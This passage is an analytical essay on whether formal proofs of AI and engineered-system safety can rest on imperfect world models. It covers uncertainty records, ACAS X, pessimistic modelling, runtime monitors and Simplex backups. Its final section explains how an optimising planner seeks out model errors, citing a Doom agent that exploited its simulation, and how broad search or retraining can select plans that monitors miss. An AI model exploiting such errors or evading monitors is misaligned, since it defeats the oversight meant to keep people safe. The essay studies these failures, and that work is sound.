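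Bailey gives some of the causes. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 becquerels per kilogram, give or take 0.82, when the true value was about 31. At the LEP particle collider near Geneva, physicists measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson for years before they found that electric trains were disturbing the result. Current leaking from the railway into the ground flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and altered the magnetic field. The physicists discovered this because improved monitoring showed variations in the field that they couldn't explain. A more careful calculation from the existing data would not have revealed the trains.

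Six leading national laboratories agreed far more closely than most groups when they compared physical standards such as lengths and masses. By the curve Bailey fitted to their results, roughly one pair in 4,000 would differ by more than five times the combined uncertainty. That is still about 400 times the rate a normal distribution predicts, and it is an extrapolation, because there were only 948 pairs. The same laboratories did no better than average on chemical measurements such as the mercury in salmon or the chromium in steel. Their skill and care were presumably the same in both cases, so the difference probably lies in how well people can control what they are measuring.

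Stated uncertainties seem to be even less reliable for quantities that depend on people. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a curve that Shlyakhter fitted to several large sets of old measurements and forecasts. According to this curve, about a quarter of physical and environmental measurements miss by more than two stated standard deviations, compared with 5% under a normal distribution. Almost half of projections of population and energy use miss by that much. However, the energy forecasters never said how much probability their ranges were supposed to contain, so Shlyakhter had to assume a figure.

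This record is evidence about how far to trust people's claims about how wrong they could be, and "one failure in a billion hours" is such a claim. The record doesn't count against the laws of physics, on which Carroll's argument rests. An error of five times a very small uncertainty is still small, and would rarely matter to someone building a trolley.

### A flight record

For whole machines, the best-known comparison of predicted with observed accidents comes from the Space Shuttle. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while its working engineers put it nearer one in 100. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in total and lost two shuttles, or about one per 68 flights.

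If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. A short record was therefore enough to refute their extreme claim, but supporting it would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss. The managers had no formal proof, so their mistake is not evidence about the quality of proofs, but it does show how much two estimates from inside one organisation can differ before accidents happen.

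### How much weight the record bears

The evidence on proofs in particular is limited to four verified programs (the three distributed systems and CompCert). Testers found at least one fault in all four, in something that people had relied on but that was outside the proof, and they found no errors of the kind the proofs were supposed to exclude.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a record of similar products gives a rough estimate of how much confidence this record justifies. With four successes out of four, an observer who knows nothing else should be 5/6, or 83%, confident that the next proved core will be free of such errors. For the complete product, meaning the proved core and its surroundings, the record is no successes out of four, so the formula gives 1/6, or 17%. Four programs is a very small sample, and they may contain bugs that nobody has found, but the gap between the two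 figures seems a roughly accurate summary of what testers have seen.

The sample is also selective. Fonseca and colleagues stress that they studied research prototypes, and a search that finds 16 bugs is easier to publish than one that finds none, so the record may make false assumptions look more common than they are. But they didn't examine the hardware or the operating system, which would make false assumptions look rarer. A larger sample would help, but showing that at most one verified system in 1,000 rests on a dangerous false assumption would require examining about 3,000 systems thoroughly and finding none. Showing a rate of one in a billion this way is not feasible.

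The critics can't get a failure rate from the record either. It shows that false assumptions existed, but very little about how often the conditions that expose them occur. A server might fall half a million requests behind every month at one company and never at another. In the earlier argument's terms, the studies measured neither ε nor the share of departures that do harm.

Critics can still fairly say that the chance that a newly released verified system relies on a false assumption is much nearer to one in two than to one in a billion. They can add that these were favourable cases, because computers and networks are artificial and people have written down how they are meant to behave. That UDP can lose messages is one of the first things a textbook mentions about it, yet people who prove theorems professionally still overlooked it. Most of what an AI system's world model would have to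 describe has no such documentation.

The proponents also have a good case. Proof removed the errors that programmers of distributed systems find hardest to avoid, and the remaining bugs were concentrated in a small area. The interface code was a few hundred lines in a typical system, and Fonseca's team built a set of tests that catches 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs at all. CompCert's developer responded to the bug reports by proving more of the compiler. Developers who work like this can prove more of the system and test the assumptions that remain. It is less clear that this carries over to a warehouse, where those assumptions cover the whole building, which has too many possible states to test overnight.

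The reliability engineers may learn most from what happened when an assumption turned out to be false, because their backup claims depend on that quantity, r. CompCert's faulty PowerPC instructions did no damage because the assembler rejected them. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, and the other two silently gave users wrong or outdated results. Fonseca and colleagues regard the crashes as serious because these systems exist to stay available. For the trolley, a controller crash is harmless if the brakes come on when the signals stop, but as bad as oil on the floor if the brakes need a command from the controller.

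## Whether a pessimistic model can make up for an inaccurate one

Proponents can answer this record by making the model pessimistic where they are uncertain, because a pessimistic model can predict poorly and still support a sound proof. Someone who doesn't know exactly how well a trolley brakes can assume that it brakes badly. A proof that works on that assumption still holds if the brakes are better. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to be conservative in this way where feasible, and accept that such a model's predictions need not always be precise.

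### Ways to build in pessimism

The simplest way to make a model pessimistic is to replace a number with a range. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary obstacle, and the model allows any braking rate between 6 and 8 m/s². The stopping distance, v²/2a, is then between 25 and 33 metres. A verifier can therefore prove that the car stops in time if it starts braking about 33 metres away, even if the braking rate varies within the range during the stop.

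The model can list what people might do without assigning probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. A pedestrian, for example, might walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second and turn at any moment. Dalrymple and colleagues favour this approach because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and readable. They note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A list of possible movements stays readable because it doesn't predict which one will happen.

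A modeller who does use probabilities can allow for a range of them. The trolley's crash bound of one in a million relied on the sensor dropping readings independently. A cautious modeller would keep the one-in-a-thousand chance of losing each reading but allow any correlation between two consecutive readings. The chance of losing both could then be as high as one in a thousand. This bound is a thousand times weaker, but it still holds when dust makes the sensor drop several readings together, as long as the one-in-a-thousand rate is right.

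These devices all produce a simple model that should permit everything the real system can do. When the real system has a detailed mathematical description, a verifier can check whether the simple model is a sound abstraction of it, as with the trolley's 10-centimetre cells. Let f be the detailed model, which gives the probabilities of the next state from each current state, and let g be the simple model. Let a be the relation that links each detailed state to the simple states that represent it. Dalrymple and colleagues require that

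f ; a ≼ a ; g,

where the semicolon means "followed by" and ≼ means, roughly, "allows nothing beyond". If we move one step in the detailed model and then simplify, we must never reach a result that is impossible when we simplify first and then move one step in the simple model. For the car, f might be a full theory of tyres on roads, and g the rule that braking stays between 6 and 8 m/s². If the theory ever gives 5, the abstraction is unsound and the verifier rejects it.

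However, f is also a mathematical description. The check can show that the range follows from a theory of tyres, but somebody still has to show that the theory matches how tyres behave on the road.

### What a lower limit costs, and what supports it

Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². That is outside the range, so the proof no longer applies. The car now needs 50 metres to stop. If it starts braking 33 metres away, it hits the obstacle at about 11.5 metres per second, or 42 kilometres per hour.

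The designer could have assumed a minimum braking rate of 3 m/s² instead. The proof would then cover the wet road, but the car would have to leave a gap of 67 metres. The table shows the effect of different limits when every car in a lane leaves enough room to stop even if the car ahead stops dead. It assumes cars are 5 metres long, and the braking rates are only illustrative.

| Lowest braking rate assumed | Conditions covered | Gap at 20 m/s | Cars per hour in one lane |
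|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | Dry road | 33 m | 1,900 |
| 4 m/s² | Wet road | 50 m | 1,300 |
| 3 m/s² | Wet road, with a margin | 67 m | 1,000 |
| 1 m/s² | Ice | 200 m | 350 |

A lower limit reduces the model error rate ε because fewer real stops fall outside the model, but the designer still has to show how small ε is. By the zero-failure rule, showing that at most one stop in a million is weaker than 3 m/s² takes about three million stops with none below that limit. A test driver who stopped once a minute, day and night, would need nearly six years, and a claim of one in a billion would take 5,700 years. The car is more likely to pass with a pessimistic limit of 3 m/s² than with a limit of 6 m/s², but the test requires the same number of stops.

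A physical argument can shorten the testing. When grip limits the braking, a rate of 3 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.31. Engineers know that water and worn tread both reduce grip, so they can test the most worn tyres they permit in the deepest water they expect, and argue that the car will brake better in anything milder. They don't have to wait for bad conditions to occur in ordinary driving, and a few hundred stops under the worst conditions might be more informative than millions of ordinary ones. This is the most favourable case for pessimistic modelling, since nobody has to predict how much rain will fall. But the tests in water don't support the limit on ice.

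Being equally cautious about statistics helps less. For the trolley, a normal curve gave a chance of less than 10⁻²³ that braking would fall ten standard deviations below its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of being more than k standard deviations from the average is at most 1/k² for any distribution with a known average and standard deviation, which is one in 100 at ten standard deviations. For this bound to reach one in a billion, the braking limit would have to be about 31,600 standard deviations below the average, which no brake could achieve.

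### Checking that behaviour stays inside the model

Engineers can test a conservative model by checking whether measured behaviour stays inside the set the model allows, which is called conformance testing. If the model predicts that the car stops in 25 to 33 metres, a stop of 30 metres conforms and a stop of 40 metres shows that the model is wrong. Conformance testing can find an error without a crash, and the same measurements can be used for many controllers.

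Measurements can also be used to decide how wide the set should be. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this for a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one. They modelled each robot as a point that can only move forwards or backwards and turn. They drove each robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its position one model step later with the model's prediction. They took the largest discrepancy they found as a bound on the gap between model and reality, and added an error of up to that size to every step of the simulation.

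The guarantee depends only on the number of comparisons. If the bound is the largest discrepancy found in N random comparisons, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the discrepancy in a new comparison from the same distribution will exceed the bound with probability at most ε. For the wheeled robot, 600 comparisons gave a bound that holds at least 99.5% of the time, with 95% confidence. This bound was also above the 99.5th percentile of all 2,400 discrepancies that Akella and colleagues collected. For the four-legged robot, 100 comparisons gave a bound that holds at least 97% of the time, at the same confidence.

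They then tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot in the simulation with the added errors. They kept one that, by the same kind of calculation, would succeed in at least 99% of random simulated scenarios. On the real robots, the chosen controllers reached their goals without a collision in all 40 runs on wheels and all 10 on legs. Measuring the model once saved a lot of testing, because they didn't have to run the rejected controllers on the real robots.

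But the formula for the gap is the zero-failure rule again, with "the error exceeded the bound" in place of "the system failed". It divides 3 by the number of comparisons, so 600 comparisons give a gap of 0.5% and 100 give 3%. A bound that holds for all but one step in a billion would take about three billion comparisons. Even that would not make the wheeled robot ultra-reliable, because it takes about 30 steps a second, so the error could exceed the bound about once a year.

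The bounds that Akella and colleagues measured are much weaker. If each step has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound, the chance that a 200-step run never exceeds it could be as low as 37%. For the four-legged robot, that chance could be as low as about 0.2%. The robots did far better than this, probably because most errors were smaller than the bound and the occasional larger one did no harm. This is good evidence that the method produces useful controllers, but 40 runs without a failure only support the claim that at most about one run in 13 fails.

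### The collision-avoidance system ACAS X

The verification of ACAS X is probably the most thorough example of a partly pessimistic model being applied to a real product. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to warn airline pilots about nearby aircraft and tell them whether to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Its core is a table of scores that a computer calculated by optimisation, using probabilities for how two aircraft might climb, descend or turn. ACAS X resembles a learned controller in that nobody wrote its individual decisions by hand.

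For *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the developers but based their proof on a separate model without those probabilities. Their specification is that two aircraft never come within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

The model is pessimistic about the pilot who receives the instruction. In the model, this pilot may take up to five seconds to react, and may meanwhile accelerate up or down at up to a third of gravity, possibly in the wrong direction. The pilot then obeys with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, but may climb or descend faster than instructed. After an urgent follow-up instruction, the pilot reacts within three seconds and accelerates with at least a third of gravity. The proof has to hold for every flight path these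 limits allow.

The model is optimistic about almost everything else. It assumes that the system has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other never changes speed or rate of climb. Jeannin and colleagues justify this by pointing out that most planes fly in straight lines most of the time.

For each instruction that ACAS X can give a pilot, researchers worked out a safe region of positions and speeds. They proved that if the other aircraft is in that region and the pilot obeys as assumed, the two aircraft never come too close. They checked the proof with KeYmaera, a computer program for proving theorems about moving systems, and then compared the safe regions with the ACAS X table at all 648,591,384,375 points on its grid.

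With a three-second reaction time, at 97.7% of the points either the table's instruction met the safety condition or no instruction would have. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table chose an instruction outside its safe region when a provably safe one was available. The 2.3% is not a failure rate, because the designers spaced the points more closely where encounters may be more dangerous, and the comparison counted every point equally, however rarely aircraft reach it.

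One of these cases was clearly a fault. Two aircraft were approaching each other, the lower one climbing and the upper one descending, and would have passed each other's altitude safely. ACAS X told the lower one not to climb. Levelling off put it on a collision course, and the two aircraft came too close about 20 seconds later. The developers traced the problem largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table and began to improve them. This result strongly supports the proponents, since the proof's simple model exposed a dangerous error in a far more elaborate one.

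Many of the other cases were false alarms caused by the model's pessimism. It assumed the pilot would follow each instruction forever, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second and would often have corrected itself. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore added a less strict condition, which accepts an instruction if a later one can still prevent a collision. Even this condition rejects some safe instructions, because it requires a single follow-up that works for every path the pilot might take in the meantime, while the real system can choose the follow-up after detecting which path the pilot has taken.

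The comparison also covers only the points on the grid. In flight, ACAS X also calculates scores for states between those points. The 2016 paper calls the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later made the model less optimistic. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, they argue that earlier analyses restricted the other aircraft so severely that the resulting guarantees were of limited use in practice. They instead treat the encounter as a game in which the other pilot makes independent decisions. The drawback of this caution is that the pilot who follows ACAS X has to manoeuvre more sharply when the other pilot's decisions are unhelpful.

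Changing assumptions like these used to take a lot of human work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the original proof took hundreds of hours, and presents a method that automatically derives an explicit safe region from a flight path. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) proves the first ACAS X model safe again by relating two versions of its safe region, so that most of the proof can use the simpler version. Reducing the work of proof makes it easier to try more cautious assumptions, such as a slower pilot, but provides no evidence about how pilots behave.

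The 2016 paper mentions a case that these assumptions about pilots would not have covered. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the older warning system, TCAS, and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. The model assumes that every pilot obeys the system within five seconds, so it does not cover a pilot who follows the controller instead, and allowing ten seconds would not change that.

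### Where margins stop working

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a safety margin only helps if engineers know the direction in which the stress acts. When a car approaches an obstacle, weaker braking is always worse, so the designer knows to assume a low figure. But for a car following close behind, the danger is that the first car brakes harder than expected. A model with only a lower limit on braking is pessimistic about hitting the obstacle but does not cover the rear-end collision. The ACAS X fault shows how easy it is to misjudge the direction, because climbing would have kept the aircraft apart in that encounter, even though "Do not climb" sounds cautious.

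In software, there is often no value that engineers can raise or lower to make a model more pessimistic. CompCert's PowerPC model omitted a 16-bit limit on one field, and changing values elsewhere in the model would not have made up for the omission. Engineers could add the limit only after they knew that the processor had one.

Missing variables are a bigger problem for pessimistic modelling than inaccurate values, although some of them don't matter. The car's model has no variables for oil, leaves or worn tyres, but all of these affect the stopping distance through the braking rate. If the lower limit on that rate is low enough, the proof covers them all, including causes that nobody thought of. Modellers should therefore put their limits on quantities that many different causes must act through. But no lower limit on the braking rate can account for a branch that falls into the road 10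 metres ahead, because the branch can cause a crash without changing that rate.

A formal bound on a model's error can fail when it leaves out a source of variation, as recent work in robotics shows. In 2025, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap published a method for bounding the difference between a simple model of a robot and a detailed simulator. The method assumed that the simulator always responds to the same command in the same way, but real robots and good simulators vary from run to run. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), they tested a controller based on the 2025 bound 1,000 times from one starting point in a simulator with such variation, and it collided with obstacles 44 times. A controller based on their new bound, which accounts for the variation, had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

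This is an improvement, and collecting the data took only about nine hours. But the new guarantee, which Sangeerth and colleagues put at 95.95%, covers the robot's average path, not each run. It also compares the model with a simulator, which they assume is close to reality. They could add the missing randomness because the simulator already contained it. No number of simulated runs will reveal something that the simulator also lacks. They plan to measure the gap directly from real-world data.

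Making the model allow almost anything would not solve these problems. An infinite bound on the gap is always correct, as Sangeerth and colleagues observe, but it is useless because no controller can be safe against an error of any size. Bengio's guardrail had the same difficulty when it kept too many theories and rejected almost every action.

Pessimistic assumptions about people can severely limit a car's speed. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 2 metres from the car's path and may step towards it at any moment at up to 2 metres per second. The pedestrian could reach the path in one second. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² from the moment the pedestrian moves, it can stop within that second only if it was going no faster than 6 metres per second, or about 22 kilometres per hour. If the model also allows the pedestrian to run at 5 metres per second, the limit falls to 2.4 metres per second, a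 jogging pace, and the car could hardly use a city street.

Human drivers go faster because they expect that people on the pavement will almost always stay there. A designer who wants a useful car has to make a similar judgement and exclude from the model some things that pedestrians could physically do. The probability that a pedestrian does one of them is then part of ε, and showing that it is below one in a billion is as hard as before. In my trolley and car examples, pessimism removes the need for accuracy only if the vehicle is still useful when the model allows everything that is physically possible.

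Designers can preserve more of a system's usefulness by being pessimistic only where it matters most. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example, the car has a backup system with a smaller safety specification and a model that assumes less about the surroundings. The backup doesn't have to drive well, so it can use assumptions that would make the main system useless. The car could also adjust its assumptions to the conditions, leaving 33 metres on a dry road, 67 on a wet one and 200 on ice. This would avoid most of the drawbacks of always assuming the worst, but the car would have to recognise ice before it needed the extra distance.

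## Whether a wrong model can be noticed in time

A car that leaves longer gaps on ice needs some way to tell that it is on ice. Any proof that holds only while the world behaves as the model describes raises the same problem. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI therefore want a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the world still matches the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators could disable an AI system when there are signs of a mismatch. Some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't be switched off safely, and Dalrymple and colleagues add that these need a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state. They also suggest limited periods of operation, which Ammann later defended.

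If this works, the model can occasionally be wrong over a billion hours of operation, as long as the monitor detects each dangerous error early enough for the backup to act.

### Deriving a monitor from a proof

A monitor that checks only the safety specification would sound its alarm when a water tank overflows, which is too late to prevent the overflow. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), which uses a water tank to explain its method, derives the monitor from the verified model instead.

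The tank holds at most m litres. At least once every T seconds, a controller reads the current volume x and chooses a flow f in litres per second, positive for filling and negative for draining. The model allows any flow from −1 to (m − x)/T and assumes that the volume then changes by f litres each second. At the highest flow allowed, the tank gains at most T × (m − x)/T = m − x litres before the next decision, which is just enough to fill it, so it never overflows in the model.

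The monitor then has to determine whether any run of the model leads from the previous reading to the present one. If one does, the proof covers what has just happened. A theorem prover turns this question into plain arithmetic. If x₀ and x₁ are two consecutive readings taken t seconds apart, the conditions are

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/T, x₁ = x₀ + f × t, x₀ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ T.

The prover does the difficult work in advance and proves that the conditions are correct. During operation, a computer only has to insert the measured values. Engineers could write such conditions by hand, but Mitsch and Platzer show how easily they could make a mistake. For example, because the model resets its stopwatch to zero after each decision, an engineer might write t = 0, even though the stopwatch has moved on by the next reading. A practical monitor also has to allow some deviation from the predicted volume,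 because the model ignores effects such as disturbances in the pipes.

The method produces three monitors. A controller monitor checks each decision before the valves move, and replaces any decision that the model doesn't allow with one that the engineers have proved safe. A model monitor compares the readings with the model afterwards, as described above. Also before the valves move, a prediction monitor calculates whether the tank could overflow if the real flow differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

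Computers cannot do exact arithmetic on real numbers, so the derived conditions still need translating into machine code. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) connected several theorem provers in *VeriPhy* to produce code with a proof, and tried it on robot hardware. They say the whole system's safety then depends on whether the physical surroundings match the model, which the monitors check. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the same kind of monitor to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safety rules for self-driving cars.

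### Handing over to a backup

A monitor needs something to switch to, and the usual design is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverifiable controller with a simple, verified one. The computer scientist Lui Sha introduces the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to verify, but a simple program can check whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the data instead.

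Often nobody can check whether a command to a vehicle is right, but a decision module can work out whether the backup controller could recover from the resulting state. If it could, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over, and the decision module returns control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the second can handle.

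Suppose the trolley's backup is a clamp that grips a rail and slows the trolley by 1.5 metres per second every second. The trolley begins to brake 2.3 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, and oil on the floor reduces its braking to 0.8 metres per second every second. A monitor that compares the trolley's loss of speed with the model's prediction has nearly a second and a half to close the clamp. If the clamp closes later than that, the trolley hits the wall. If the backup were a second set of brakes on the same wheels, noticing the oil would not help, because the oil would weaken those brakes too.

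The engineers therefore need to know which states the backup can recover from, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on safe switching. According to Sha, they also need to verify that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault in a stated list. So the backup's proof depends on a model of what can go wrong. That model can be much smaller than the main one, which makes the design attractive. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this design for vehicles and drones that use large AI models.

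Limiting how long a system runs helps most with departures from the model that last. Suppose oil gets onto the floor once in 10,000 hours and stays there until an inspector finds it. With monthly inspections, the trolley runs on an oily floor for an average of 360 hours each time. With hourly inspections, the average is half an hour, or 720 times less. But hourly inspections don't help with oil that someone spills a second before the trolley brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that a verifier has less to work out when the proof only has to cover a short period.

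### Multiplying two modest figures

Suppose the world departs from the trolley's model once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor or the backup fails in one such departure in 1,000. The rate of unhandled departures is then

10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The crash rate can't be higher than this, and it is lower if some unhandled departures are harmless. To show 10⁻⁷ directly at 95% confidence, a fleet of 100 trolleys would have to run for 34 years without a crash. The two factors are much easier to test. If no departure occurs, the first takes 30,000 hours of operation, which the fleet can log in under two weeks. For the second, engineers can stage 3,000 departures on a test track, which takes about ten days at one every five minutes. Since each result has 95% confidence, the owner can have at least 90% confidence in the product.

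This is the best answer so far to the argument that validating a model takes as long as testing the system, but the multiplication is correct only if one in 1,000 is the chance of failure *given a real departure*. Suppose the engineers stage departures by loosening the brakes, and the monitor calculates the trolley's speed from the turning of its wheels. It detects the weak braking in all 3,000 tests. On real oil, however, the wheels lock and slide, so the monitor reads a speed of zero, as if the trolley had stopped. If half of all real departures involve oil, the monitor misses at least that half, and the rate of unhandled departures is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 500 times the calculated figure.

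Waiting for 3,000 real departures would avoid this mistake, but it would again take the fleet 34 years. If the owner counts departures by counting alarms, the first figure leaves out the departures that the monitor misses, so both factors come out too low for the same reason.

An owner who wants one in a billion has to reduce the risk by another factor of 100, for instance by adding a second monitor and backup that fail in one of every 100 departures. That works only if the two pairs fail independently, the assumption that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested with 27 versions of one program.

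Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of the million inputs. If each version had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have failed together on about 170 inputs. The actual number was so much higher that Knight and Leveson could reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments confirmed the result, though some people disputed how far to trust such experiments.

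The programs in the experiment failed often enough for their joint failures to be observed. Parts reliable enough for an ultra-reliable system would seldom fail together, which is why a century of testing would probably have shown no joint failures in Butler and Finelli's earlier example. So although experiments can refute the assumption that failures are independent in unreliable systems, they cannot confirm it in extremely reliable ones.

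A formula for the amount of dependence wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would have to check the formula at these levels too. If three versions run once a second, each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without any assumption about dependence, it could be anything from zero to about 1% per hour.

Engineers have physical reasons to expect separate pieces of hardware to fail independently, and they can look for similar reasons to expect that two monitors won't fail together. The trolley's second monitor could measure the distance to the wall with a laser, which works whether or not the wheels are turning. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a layered Simplex design for AI agents, cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry is a fault shared by every copy of a program and the established defence is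 to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor, because AI components are prone to shared faults. The reliability engineers' two-channel argument avoids multiplying failure rates, but it requires a backup that is probably perfect.

Using different designs can also cause confusion. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) warns that monitors, simulations and safety cases may each interpret uncertainty or acceptable risk differently. Engineers have to agree on what counts as a departure from the model while using equipment that fails for different reasons.

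### Harm that comes before the alarm

A monitor that detects every departure from the model may still detect one too late. Suppose the water tank holds 100 litres, currently contains 95, and the controller acts every 10 seconds. The model allows an inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If a worn valve lets in 0.6, the tank receives 6 litres by the next reading. The monitor correctly raises the alarm, but the tank has already overflowed by a litre.

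Mitsch and Platzer designed the prediction monitor for this case. If the engineers know that the flow is never more than 0.1 above the chosen value, the monitor rejects any choice above 0.4, and the tank doesn't overflow. But the 0.1 is another claim about the world. If the valve jams open and lets in 2 litres per second, the prediction monitor's guarantee fails along with the original one. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. In that case, their monitors still detect departures at each reading, but the fallback can only reduce the damage.

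How serious this is depends on whether the backup can act before the harm becomes permanent. The monitor has over a second to respond to a trolley on oil, and might have hours if the temperature in a power station is rising slowly. An engineered virus may spread for days before anyone has symptoms, and no backup controller can undo its release.

Proponents reply that operators can check before they take an irreversible step, as Omohundro's gatekeeper would. A laboratory could also grow a new organism in a sealed room for months before anyone considers releasing it. Such checks probably prevent many disasters. But when the operators release the organism, they still rely on the world model and on the room's resemblance to the outside world, because nobody has yet seen what happens outside. Monitoring therefore reduces the accuracy a model needs much less for irreversible steps than for reversible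 ones.

### Departures that no sensor records

A monitor derived from a model checks only the quantities in the model. For the tank, these are the flow, the volume and the time. If someone pours poison into the water, every reading still satisfies the conditions, since the model contains no variable for what is in the water.

But a monitor can often detect the effects of something the model omits. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a bouncing ball. In the model, the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the proof shows that it never rises above its starting height. A real ball loses speed at every bounce, so it violates the monitor's conditions the first time it hits the ground. The monitor can therefore show that the model is wrong without measuring how the rubber deforms.

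This sensitivity also causes false alarms. A real ball bounces lower than the model predicts, which sets off the alarm even though the ball stays below its starting height. If a warehouse has one false alarm a day and one real departure in 10,000 hours, more than 99% of its alarms are false. People who work there will be tempted to ignore the alarms or widen the slack. A better model would allow the ball to lose any share of its speed, which would remove the ball's false alarms without weakening the proof.

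Some designs look for problems whose cause is unknown. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, add an uncertainty monitor to the Simplex architecture. The usual rule switches controllers when the system nears the edge of its safe range, and theirs can also switch based on the monitor's output. They show that this handles a class of software and physical failures, though it still relies on the system's existing sensors.

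A wrong model is harder to notice in AI systems, because the monitor often checks a description of the surroundings supplied by a neural network. If the network fails to recognise a pedestrian, the controller and the monitor both receive a description of an empty road. Zheng and colleagues want such components to report "unknown" when their operating assumptions fail or their uncertainty is too high, so that the rest of the system can respond. That would help when the network's uncertainty estimate is sound, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine-learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations, where a world model is also most likely to fail. A separate sensor that doesn't need to recognise objects, such as a radar that measures only distance, seems a better safeguard.

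### A planner that searches for high scores

The departures considered so far are accidents that happen at some rate whatever the system does. An AI system that uses the world model to choose its plans changes that rate. Suppose a planner is set to find the fastest deliveries, and the model overestimates the floor's grip in one corner of the warehouse. The model then predicts that the trolley can safely go faster there, so routes through that corner get the best scores. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, so it chooses one of these routes without any aim to deceive. Errors that make a plan look worse than it is have no such effect, because the planner discards those plans.

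Suppose the model is wrong about only one plan in 100,000, but overrates that plan enough to rank it above every correctly rated one. A planner draws plans at random and picks the one the model rates highest.

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan relies on a model error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 99.995% |

The model is equally accurate in every row, so the model error rate ε that matters for safety depends on how the system chooses its actions as well as on the model and the world.

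David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber saw this happen in 2018, when they trained a game-playing agent inside a learned simulation of the video game Doom. The agent had to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. It learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from throwing any, but these did not work in the real game. In one version, it survived for about 2,100 time steps in the simulation but only about 190 in the real game, roughly as long as an agent that moved at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulation more random, the agent did worse in it but much better in the real game, probably because it could no longer rely on the simulation's precise errors. The simulation was crude by current standards. A better one would contain fewer errors, but a stronger planner would also search more widely for them.

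This makes past trials a poor guide to a more capable planner. A planner that compares ten plans has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 missions without choosing a plan that relies on a model error. If it does, its owner could claim under the zero-failure rule that at most one mission in 1,000 relies on such an error. If an upgrade then lets the planner compare a million plans, almost every mission will rely on one, even though the warehouse, the trolley and the model have not changed. The owner would have to restart the count after every improvement to the planner, and the shared records of many trolleys would not carry over either.

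The same effect can weaken monitors. Suppose the monitor misses one model error in 1,000, so that only one plan in 100 million is both overrated and undetected. A planner that compares a million plans and rejects any that would set off the monitor has a 1% chance of choosing such a plan. If it compares a billion, the thousandfold increase in search cancels the monitor's thousandfold protection, and the chance is back to 99.995%. This can happen even if the planner has no access to the monitor, because developers who keep retraining the planner until the alarms stop may themselves be selecting for errors the monitor misses.

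One reply is that if a conservative model allows everything the world can do, a planner can compare any number of plans without finding one that is safe in the model but dangerous in reality, because no such plan exists. This is correct, and it is a strong reason to keep the verifier's model separate from the one the planner uses for prediction. But it requires a model with no dangerous omissions anywhere the planner can reach, which is a stricter condition than a low average error rate.

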